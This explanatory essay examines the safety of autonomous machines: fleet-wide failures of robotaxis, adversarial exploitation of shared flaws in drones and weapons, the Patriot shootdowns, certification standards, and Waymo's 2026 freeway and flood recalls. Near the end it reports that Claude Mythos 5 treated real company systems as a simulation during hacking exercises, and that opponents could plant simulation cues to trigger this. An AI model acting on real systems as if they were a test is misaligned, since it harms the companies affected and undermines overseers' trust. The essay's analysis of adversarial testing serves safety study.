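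Clearing the road after a minor knock is sensible, and so is stopping after hitting a person. The accident became dangerous because the car misclassified the collision, then started to clear the road without checking that nobody was underneath it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. A rule could require the car to stay where it is unless it can confirm that the space beneath and around it is clear. Such a rule would have covered this accident without anyone having to foresee it, but it would also leave more cars standing in traffic after harmless bumps.

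An unnecessary stop can hurt people too. Engadget, citing a TechCrunch investigation, reports that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury among people who tested Waymo and Zoox vehicles, often because the car had detected debris that did not exist. Contractors at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also described software shutdowns that stopped the car abruptly. A more sensitive checker would miss fewer real obstacles but cause more unnecessary stops.

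The problem grows when many machines stop for the same reason. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they had crossed thousands of such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late.

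In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, ten remote workers can each answer 120 requests for help an hour. They have little to do on a normal day, when the fleet sends about 200 requests an hour. If a power cut makes every car send a request within a few minutes, the last one waits about 40 minutes. The staffing is adequate only if the cars need help at different times, which is the same mistaken assumption of independence that undermines voting. A larger team would shorten the queue, but employing one worker per car would largely defeat the purpose of making the cars autonomous.

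At least 100 robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in 2026. Stopping might have been reasonable for any single car that could not continue, but a hundred cars stopping at once can trap other drivers and delay ambulances. An engineer who assesses a fallback one vehicle at a time will therefore underestimate the harm it can cause. The assessment should include the case where the whole fleet uses the fallback at once.

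Whether a stop is safe also depends on where the machine stops. A red signal works well on a railway because the railway also controls the trains behind the one that stops. A hospital robot that stops in a doorway during a fire can hold the fire door open. Restricting machines to places where stopping is harmless would help, but a robot that carries blood samples between wards can't avoid doorways.

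### Designing for events nobody predicted

Computer scientists have also tried to give machines something better to do than stop. Marron and colleagues, whose advice to slow down when nothing makes sense is one example, propose a longer list of design principles. Among them are these:

- Probe the unfamiliar. A robot whose path is blocked could examine the object, look up similar images and nudge it gently to find out whether it is an empty box.
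- Keep track of what has already failed, so that the robot does not repeat the same useless attempt like a fly at a window.
- Look ahead by simulating the next few moments or by using other cameras in the building.
- Copy others. If every car has queued in one lane and the other lane is empty, the empty one is probably blocked.
- Ask for help, and let bystanders give it even when the machine has not detected a problem.
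- Give the machine responsibilities as well as goals. A taxi that cannot finish a trip should help the passenger find another way to travel, not just cancel the ride.

These principles address the right problem because they cover kinds of trouble rather than particular objects. If a robot had been told to stop when staff wave their arms, and someone was there to wave, it could stop at the plastic sheet even if its camera missed the sheet.

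There is little evidence for these ideas, though. Marron and colleagues compiled the list from discussions with scientists and professionals and extended it after a workshop for students. They call it preliminary, and they did not build a machine that follows it or measure whether such a machine copes better. Some of the ideas have been partly tried elsewhere, with mixed results. Winfield's robot used simulation to look ahead, and Waymo's cars ask for help. At the school bus in Austin, asking for help failed, and copying others would have failed too, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

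The principles can also conflict. Nudging an unknown object can help a robot identify a cardboard box, but it could hurt a patient who has collapsed under a blanket. Someone has to decide when the robot should probe and when it should keep its distance, which requires the knowledge of the situation that the robot lacks.

A proper test would use situations the developers had not seen. Koopman warns that closed tracks and simulators test only what somebody has thought of, but that person need not be the designer. A hospital could ask its porters to obstruct the corridors however they chose, with soft dummies in place of people, and record whether the robot slows down, asks for help or drives on. If it handled 60 such obstacles without a dangerous mistake, its failure rate on obstacles devised by the porters would be below about one in twenty, by the rule of three. That result would be modest,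 but it would directly measure how the robot behaves in situations its designers did not prepare it for.

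## What changes when an opponent chooses the inputs?

Unlike the porters who set up obstacles for a hospital robot, an enemy wants the machine to fail and can keep trying until it does. A failure rate measures how often dangerous inputs occur by chance, so it no longer shows how safe the machine is once somebody produces those inputs on purpose.

Suppose one combination of inputs makes a patrol drone fire on its own side, and it occurs once in a billion hours of ordinary flying. A thousand such drones flying day and night would fly 8.76 million hours a year, so their owner could expect the accident about once in 114 years. That meets the standard for flight-control software. But if an enemy finds the combination and can reproduce it with a radio transmitter, the same signal works on every drone within range, because they all run the same program. The expected number of failures rises from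 0.009 a year to as many as 1,000 in an afternoon, with no change to the drones. Three billion hours of ordinary flying without a failure would show that the accident rarely happens by chance, but would be almost no evidence about whether an enemy could cause it.

### Finding the input

An enemy who captures one drone can copy its software and test it on ordinary computers. If the drone receives ten inputs a second and a fatal one arrives on average once in a billion flight hours, then one input in 3.6 × 10^13 is fatal. A thousand computers, each trying 100,000 inputs a second in the same proportions as in ordinary flying, would find a fatal input after about 100 hours on average.

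Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes and other misbehaviour. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches, then keep the inputs that reach somewhere new and alter those further. This can make the search much faster than blind guessing. Suppose a fault lies behind a check for a four-character code, and each character has 256 possible values. Blind guessing may take 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, attempts. If the program checks one character at a time, the fuzzer can detect each correct character and needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. If the program compares all four at once, the fuzzer can't tell a partly correct guess from a wrong one and may again need billions of attempts.

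AI systems can get past that obstacle by reading the code. They can look for an assumption the programmer made, construct an input that violates it, run the program, and revise the input if the program doesn't fail. A careful reader of the Ariane software could have noticed the limit of 32,767 without simulating a launch.

Such searches find flaws, but the number depends heavily on the target. Hutchison's team found more than 150 bugs by corrupting robots' messages, a method related to fuzzing, while a Claude agent found only two in and around the partly verified compression library. Even there, an attacker would have needed only one of the two, which let a small file crash the program.

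An opponent can't look for flaws in a learned component by reading lines of code, but can still search for inputs that fool it, using the network's confidence as a guide. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a study in which image classifiers were more than 99.6% confident that pictures resembling static or wavy lines showed animals or other objects. An opponent could paint such a picture on a lorry, although one would not appear on a battlefield by chance.

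The maker can run the same searches first, with access to the source code and months to do it. This helps a lot, because an attacker with the same tools will mostly rediscover flaws that the maker has already fixed. But the maker has to find every dangerous flaw, because an attacker needs only one. If a program has 100 dangerous flaws and the maker fixes 90, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of finding each of the remaining 10 still has a 65% chance of finding at least one.

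### Scharre's argument about weapons

Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied this worry to weapons that select and attack targets on their own. He set aside whether such weapons would be legal or ethical, and assumed that they would work properly in most conditions. His argument has four premises:

1. Complex systems sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw, and testing can make this rarer but can't rule it out.
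2. The damage from a failure depends on how hazardous the task is and how long it takes before a person can intervene.
3. Identical weapons share their flaws.
4. An enemy looks for those flaws and exploits them.

He concludes that a fully autonomous weapon can do far more damage when it fails than a similar weapon that waits for a person's approval. In the worst case, a whole fleet would attack its own side until it ran out of ammunition.

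The first premise comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can respond. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because any failure rate above zero makes an accident certain eventually, whether in ten years or ten thousand. Scharre himself gives the best counterexample. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and as of testimony to Congress in 2003, it had never lost a submarine certified under that programme. Scharre doubts that every military unit in every country could match that discipline, which seems right.

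For the second premise, Scharre compares weapons that could use the same sensor to find enemy radars:

| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | about 4.5 minutes | one |
| Harpy, which circles until it finds a radar | over 2.5 hours | one |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | one for each missile it carries |

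The Harpy has over 30 times as long as the HARM to come across something that its software mistakes for an enemy radar. A person also needs time to understand what is wrong before they can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open.

The F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific illustrates the third premise. All eight aircraft suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line.

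The fourth premise separates weapons from power stations, where everyone involved wants the system to work. An enemy can break into the software, feed it false data (spoofing), or exploit its predictable behaviour. The last method requires no break-in or false data. For example, somebody who knows that a hospital robot drives through clear plastic can exploit that by hanging up a sheet.

Operators need a weapon to be predictable so that they know when it is safe to use, but commanders don't want the enemy to predict it, as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). Commanders may also put other aims ahead of safety. For example, a commander may want radio silence for a surprise attack even if it stops an operator from shutting down a weapon that misbehaves.

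### The Patriot shootdowns

The 2003 invasion of Iraq tests the argument. The coalition deployed 60 batteries of Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In two of its 11 engagements, Patriot destroyed friendly aircraft.

On 24 March a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. Three safeguards failed together. The software classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft did not work, a problem already known from training. The operator, who had to approve any launch, accepted the classification. A US Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

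The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, probably because of electromagnetic interference, but the operator didn't know this and brought the battery to "ready". Because the battery was in automatic mode, this caused it to fire. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it targeted that aircraft.

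Human supervision prevented neither shootdown. According to Scharre, it did keep them from becoming a massacre, because people could halt the system after each mistake. Some evidence supports this counterfactual claim. A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar. Batteries had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The error behind the first shootdown could therefore have recurred many times if nobody had been able to stop the Patriot. Scharre accepts that the error behind the second was probably too unusual to recur.

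UNIDIR is more pessimistic about human-machine teams. It argues that adding a person as a backup can cause accidents, because people relax when they trust a machine and often don't fully understand what it is doing. The second shootdown fits this argument well, since it happened as an operator took the battery out of a safety mode. People do better when they have a reason to doubt the machine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. The Patriot operators had no similar clue that their screens were wrong.

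No enemy caused either shootdown, so the incidents support the first two premises much better than the fourth. But they suggest what an enemy might try. Because a person in the loop can be predictable too, someone who could deliberately create a false missile track would only have had to wait for the operator's normal response.

### Are soldiers any better?

The roboticist Ron Arkin argues that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also make mistakes and sometimes commit atrocities. A robot would not be angry, frightened or out for revenge. Lin and colleagues, who adopt Arkin's standard, cite a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating a non-combatant when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

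This is a serious reply, but it concerns the average, while Scharre's argument concerns the worst case. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each independently have a 1% chance per month of wrongly shooting somebody. They will cause about ten wrong shootings a month, and a month with 50 is practically impossible. Suppose instead that 1,000 robots share a flaw that triggers by chance in one month out of 1,000, and that each robot then wrongly shoots one person. They average one wrong shooting a month, a tenth of the soldiers' figure, but all 1,000 happen in the same month. If an enemy can trigger the flaw every month, the robots' average rises to 1,000 a month, far above the soldiers'.

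### Limits that do not depend on foresight

Tight limits on time, place and ammunition are a better safeguard because they work even if nobody knows what the flaw is. A drone with 20 minutes of fuel and two missiles can hit at most two wrong targets, and only within those 20 minutes. These physical limits are also hard for an enemy to remove. A software boundary is less dependable because a drone that receives false satellite positions may cross it while computing that it is still inside.

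When Scharre wrote, at least 30 countries had air and missile defences that could fire without waiting for approval. He thinks these defences are clearly valuable because people are too slow to stop a large missile attack. The systems protect ships, bases and vehicles where people are present and can physically switch them off.

Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operators. It can attack only targets that people have already approved, attack those targets and also defend itself, or go on choosing new targets. Scharre calls the last option "fail-deadly". With that option, an enemy who jams the radio link decides when the weapon stops being under human control.

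### The American testing rule

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest published version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, so it does not treat the enemy's actions as random. It also requires limits on where a weapon operates and a way to terminate its use, as US senator Gallego (2026) summarises in a letter to the defence secretary. The 2023 revision added a working group and a flowchart for officials but no major new restrictions, according to Breaking Defense.

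On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September without any widely reported replacement. Yearly reviews make sense if attackers' tools improve every few months, provided the reviews don't just loosen the tests.

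The Pentagon is planning for more weapons and less direct control. Its new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting guidance approved in April describes a future shift from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even human monitoring may not continue after deployment. Congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was deployed, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't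 always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten were a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

The quality of any test against an adaptive adversary depends on who plays the adversary. A buyer could ask how long a skilled team with a captured copy of the weapon needed to make it attack the wrong target. The buyer would learn more from an answer such as three days than from a record of a million hours without an accident.

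### Anthropic's objection

Reliability was one issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said current AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, though he did not reject such weapons in principle.

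Mondaq reports that Trump's June memorandum calls for contract terms ensuring that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system. An enemy could attack a switch that lets a supplier stop a weapon. But the government's security argument is about who controls the model, so it doesn't address Amodei's point about whether the model is reliable.

Anthropic's later findings support him. In the hacking exercises that reached real companies, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly treated real systems as part of a simulation. Nobody had planned the mixture of signals that led to this, but an opponent who learned of the weakness could deliberately plant signs of a simulation.

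## What can a certificate issued before deployment assure?

Few buyers or regulators can test a machine themselves by trying to make it fail, so they usually rely on a certificate, whose value depends on what somebody checked. A certificate can attest that engineers followed a process, that an argument for the machine's safety is sound, or that its measured performance met a target. A car can satisfy all three and still later drive into a closed freeway lane.

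### Process, argument and measurement

Certification under DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, covers the process used to develop the software. The standard sorts software by the worst harm a failure could cause. The most critical software must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing the code to written requirements and testing every requirement. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself.

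The A320's rule for releasing its spoilers had three conditions, and four tests would be enough to show this:

| Left leg loaded | Right leg loaded | Wheels above 72 knots | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | released |
| no | yes | no | withheld |
| yes | no | no | withheld |
| no | yes | yes | released |

The second test is the Warsaw landing, where the software withheld the spoilers as its specification required, so it would have passed a check against that specification. A process standard gives good assurance that a program matches its specification, but much less that the specification suits the conditions the program will meet.

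ISO 26262 plays a similar role for cars. It deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, so it does not cover a case where a camera and its software work exactly as designed and still miss a plastic sheet.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hospital robot's maker might claim that the robot will not injure anyone, support this with claims about its brakes, sensors and speed limits, and attach test results to each. An independent assessor then looks for gaps. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address, but it sets no pass mark for safety. Makers must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the machine is in use. A safety case is a better basis for trust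 than a completed process, because a reader can see which claim depends on which evidence. But a well-argued case can still omit plastic sheeting if neither the maker nor the assessor thinks of it.

Measured performance needs no such argument, but the targets that a company can reach before deployment are usually weak. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require 50,000 test miles at each phase for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with ten times that rate would still have a 15% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than those drivers would take about 800,000 miles without one. The mileage requirement therefore excludes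 terrible cars but few others, and California sensibly requires a safety case as well.

### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the harm that ISO 26262 leaves out, where a car works as designed but the design is inadequate. It divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For the hospital robot, the four groups might include these:

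| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An empty corridor | A wet floor that doubles the stopping distance |
| Unknown | A balloon that the robot happens to treat as a person | A clear plastic sheet across the corridor |

Developers shrink the known hazardous group by improving the design or restricting where the machine works. They shrink the unknown hazardous group by searching for its members through long drives in varied conditions, randomly generated simulations and expert analysis of what might confuse the sensors. Under ISO 21448, developers can argue that the remaining risk is low enough, for example because the car drove a target number of hours without a dangerous event. They don't have to prove that the search found everything, but they should keep watching for hazards after release.

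Statisticians can estimate how much a search has missed, though ISO 21448 does not require this method. The chance that the next trip brings a new kind of trouble is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of trips. If 10,000 delivery trips have included 30 kinds of trouble that occurred once each, about three trips in every thousand will bring a new kind. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the new trouble will be, and it holds only if future trips resemble past ones.

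The four groups classify situations, but the danger also depends partly on the software. A stopped school bus was a known situation that Waymo's cars handled until an update changed their predictions. Each release can move situations from the known safe group to the unknown hazardous one, and a certificate for the previous release will not show which situations have moved.

### Checking the certificate while the machine runs

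In *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) considered software that detects when an aircraft is about to go out of control and tries to prevent it. Loss-of-control accidents and the events that lead to them are rare and unanticipated. The software must work correctly when one of these events occurs, and it must not cause new problems on flights when none does.

Rushby argues that this is an extreme example of trends that undermine much of standards-based certification. Makers now assemble software from components, integrate it in complex ways, modify it continually and let it adapt as it runs. Robotaxi software fits most of that description. Evidence gathered under a process standard is about a particular program doing the tasks in its specification, so it loses value when the program changes every few weeks or has to do a task that nobody specified.

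Rushby's alternative has two parts. The first is a safety case with explicit goals, evidence and argument, so that assessors can consider directly whether the evidence covers rare conditions. The second is to do some of the checking while the machine is working, which Rushby calls "just-in-time certification".

The proof about the hospital robot's brakes illustrates the second part. One premise of the proof is that braking slows the robot by at least 1 metre per second every second. The robot can measure its deceleration whenever it brakes. If a wet floor has halved that rate, the robot can lower its top speed from 1.3 to 0.95 metres per second when it has one metre clear ahead. The certificate then covers the robot's safety only while certain conditions hold, and the robot itself checks them.

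This would be an improvement, because many of the accidents described earlier involved a false assumption that a program could have tested. But the robot can detect the wet floor only by braking on it, and it has no measurement that would test whether its camera can detect every barrier. The checks are also software that matters only in rare conditions, so Rushby's worry applies to them too.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, treat certification as more a legal assessment than a scientific one, in which an independent body determines whether a system complies with regulations. They observe that most existing standards contain little about autonomy or uncertainty, so they propose viewing an autonomous machine as three layers and certifying each differently. The lowest layer handles quick reactions, such as braking.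 The middle layer applies rules, such as stopping at a red light. The top layer applies principles when the rules conflict or do not fit, as when a car briefly drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

Engineers have established methods for certifying the lowest layer, and they could check the middle layer against the written rules if somebody translated those rules into precise specifications. The top layer handles unanticipated inputs and is the hardest to certify because no rule determines the right answer. The scheme also works only if the machine's layers are separable. If one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, an assessor cannot separately inspect the part that applies the rules.

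Fisher and colleagues add that a certifier sometimes has to know why a machine acted as it did. A car may break the speed limit because it has the limit wrong, or because speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. Someone watching from the roadside couldn't tell which, but the first case calls for better perception and the second for a judgement about priorities.

### Waymo's freeway service

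Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, at first only around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The spring dates below come from the recall report published by NHTSA. Most of the autumn dates come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

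| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates 3,871 cars, files a recall and begins returning to freeways |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
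| 6 November | Waymo changes its operations to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a further recall, covering 4,488 cars, with no final remedy yet |

Press accounts differ on some details. *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return to freeways on 29 July, but the recall report gives 25 June as the start. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) dates an entry by three cars near Burlingame to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places it in the week before 17 November, which better fits the three entries of 9 November.

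Approval beforehand might have prevented this, since roadworks are among the most foreseeable hazards on a freeway and an authority could have demanded tests on them. Ordinary test driving would probably not have been enough. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once in 2,000 freeway miles and wrongly enters one in a hundred. In 50,000 test miles it would meet about 25 closures and have a 78% chance of handling them all correctly. A fleet that drives a million freeway miles a month would meet about 500 and enter about five. Testing the car specifically on closures would have been far more informative. If it handled 300 varied closures without a mistake, that would show that it probably enters fewer than one in a hundred.

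Monitoring after deployment worked rather well at first. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries on 20 April, the day after five of them, and met the day after the seven in the Bay Area. Only the entry of 11 April waited longer. The repairs were weaker. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written in June, Koopman lists three problems, floods, school buses and freeways, where Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and more incidents followed. Koopman, who helped to write UL 4600, asks why anyone should believe in the next quick fix. The list is selective, because fixes that work attract no attention, but the autumn entries make the question harder to dismiss.

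Waymo attributed the spring entries to cars putting avoidance of other freeway hazards ahead of avoiding the construction zone, failing to recognise the zone, or both. These causes are the mistaken priority and the mistaken belief that Fisher and colleagues distinguish. The June update addressed both and also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which doesn't help when the car fails to detect the zone.

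The filing that Wilkins quotes attributes the autumn entries to cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but doesn't explain why this happened. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that patrol or construction vehicles, as well as cones, marked the autumn closures, so a fix built around cones and ramp signs may have been too narrow. Another part of the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That part may therefore not have applied on Interstate 280, where a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

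The service had also changed since the spring. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, because the others could not yet drive on freeways without a person. The November recall covers the fifth and sixth generations, and Waymo had added Austin's freeways to the service in September. The June fix therefore had to work in a different fleet from the one in which Waymo had found the fault, though this does not show that the newer system or the new city caused the entries.

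The fix may have partly worked. There were 13 entries in 38 days in spring and 11 in 40 days in autumn, so if the cars drove many more freeway miles in the later period, the rate per mile fell. Outsiders can't calculate that rate without Waymo's freeway mileage. The entries were also clustered, with five, seven and three on single days, so the 24 entries represent far fewer than 24 independent mistakes.

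### A flood outside the forecast

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and went ahead at reduced speed. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle, but here the car needed to stop. The flood swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

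Waymo narrowed its operating domain the same day. As an interim remedy for all 3,791 cars, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when the risk of flooding was high. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still being developed and required an amended report describing that remedy.

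Nine days later, the remedy did not keep robotaxis out of floods in Atlanta. Waymo explained in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) that the streets had flooded before the weather service sent a flash-flood advisory. One of the newspaper's journalists got stuck three times on a single ride. Waymo said that official alerts were only one of its inputs, but it did not answer the paper's question about what a car would do if something other than weather, such as a burst water main, flooded the road.

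Narrowing the domain is often the quickest remedy, and it is better than leaving a known fault in service. But even if a car is certified only for unflooded roads, the car or its operator must still know in time where the floodwater is. If neither can tell when the limit applies, the certificate protects nobody. Koopman similarly concludes that temporary operating restrictions are hard to make work because unexpected situations keep arising.

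Stopping the whole service is cruder and depends less on the car, but somebody still has to decide to stop before the streets flood. Waymo paused service in six cities in May and again in the Bay Area on 18 November, as reported in CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026).

### Who approves, and who watches afterwards

Authorities divide the work between approval and later supervision in quite different ways:

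| Regime | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The maker certifies its own vehicles | Investigations and recalls for safety defects |
| California | Permits for each phase of testing and for deployment, with a safety case | Incident data, notices of traffic violations, limits on the permit, suspension |
| United Kingdom, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government authorises the vehicle, and a company takes responsibility for how it drives | Inspectors, fines, changes to the authorisation or its withdrawal |
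| United Nations rules | An authority approves a vehicle type, and other countries recognise the approval | Reports from the maker on performance in use |
| European Union, Machinery Regulation | The maker assesses most machines, and an outside body assesses certain learned components | Market surveillance, with a new assessment after some changes |

The American federal system hardly counts as certification under the definition that Fisher and colleagues use, because no independent body checks the vehicle first. Makers certify their vehicles against federal standards that cover such things as brakes and airbags. In both the freeway and flood recalls, Waymo was reporting a defect rather than a breach of any standard, so the space on the form for a violated standard is blank. The follow-up to a recall is more formal, requiring eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, as NHTSA reminded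 Waymo in its letter about the floods.

California requires companies to move through permit stages. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one. A deployment permit also has an approved operating domain, which the state can widen. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* notes that the DMV widened the company's domain on 21 November 2025, adding areas including San Diego and Sacramento.

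Under the April rules, the DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or the weather in which its cars drive. The order of 11 November was one such targeted restriction. It barred Waymo from freeways but let a city service of more than half a million trips a week continue. CBS News reports that the order will stand until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The order applies only in California, and Waymo chose to stop its freeway service elsewhere.

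The British Act's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than the average driver's, which answers the complaint that averages include drunk and distracted drivers. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information. The government planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

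A United Nations regulation in force since 2021 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote in June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving. The draft combines all three kinds of certificate: an audit of the company's safety management, a safety case, and tests on tracks and roads. It also requires monitoring after approval.

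The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, would cover the hospital robot but not a robotaxi. It requires an outside assessment when a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", though whether a network that stops learning before sale qualifies is open to dispute. An unplanned change to a machine already in use, including a software change, can require a fresh assessment if it creates a new hazard. That partly answers Rushby's point about continual modification, but somebody has to notice that the change created the hazard. Waymo noticed that a change had created one around school buses only once its cars were passing them.

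None of these regimes lets an authority foresee failures that the maker could not. They differ more in how quickly and precisely an authority can act after a failure. In the freeway case, the federal recall in June documented a repair that did not last, while California's order removed only the part of the service that had failed. An authority that can remove the faulty part within days protects people better than one that examines the system for longer beforehand but has no power afterwards, though it still depends on companies to report incidents promptly.

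### Releasing a machine in stages

Staged release means starting with a few machines or easy conditions and adding more if the record is good. Suppose a new version of the software has a fault that shows up once in 500,000 miles, and engineers need a week after its first appearance to withdraw the version. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that drives 4 million miles a week, the fault would appear within a day or so and happen about eight more times before the withdrawal. If only 200 of the cars had the new version, the fault would take two and a half weeks to appear, on average, but would probably not happen again before the withdrawal. The smaller release would take the company a few weeks longer but expose the public to one or two mistakes instead of about nine.

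The stages of a release have to include the conditions that matter, and the results of each have to influence the next. Waymo also released its freeway service to one group of cities at a time. But it added Miami in May, after the six entries in Phoenix, so starting in the early cities did little to protect the later ones.

The main objection is that the public bears the risk of discovering failures. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but a road worker has not agreed to the risk and gains little from it. Failures also burden city services. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company, reports that San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the power cut of December 2025 and spent almost three hours on the line. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Teamsters (2026), the union that represents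 many truck drivers, has sued to overturn California's new rules for driverless heavy trucks and wants the state to study the consequences before allowing the trucks. The union has jobs to protect, but it is right that a mistake by an 80,000-pound truck could be far worse than one by a taxi.

Delaying deployment until safety is certain can also lead to injuries. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers would cause about 620 more injury crashes a year than its cars do over the same 200 million miles. Under the stricter comparison described earlier, the difference is still about 120. Some robotaxi trips replace bus rides or would not otherwise have happened, so the true benefit is smaller. Even so, keeping every robotaxi off city streets until someone could rule out unknown hazards would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented.

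That argument depends on a long record in the same conditions, so it doesn't apply to freeways, trucks or a new company's first car. It also doesn't justify leaving a known fault in service while engineers work on it. Keeping Waymo off the freeways mostly makes its passengers' trips longer.

A company can also reduce the public's share of the risk while it keeps searching for faults. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can brake if a car heads for a closed lane. At the rates supposed earlier, a fleet would meet 500 closures a month. To show with 95% confidence that it would enter fewer than one a month on average, Waymo would need about 1,500 closures in a row without a mistake, or 3 million miles of driving. At 50 mph this takes 60,000 hours, a year's work for about 30 drivers. A robotaxi company can afford that, although a significant change to the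 software would restart the count.
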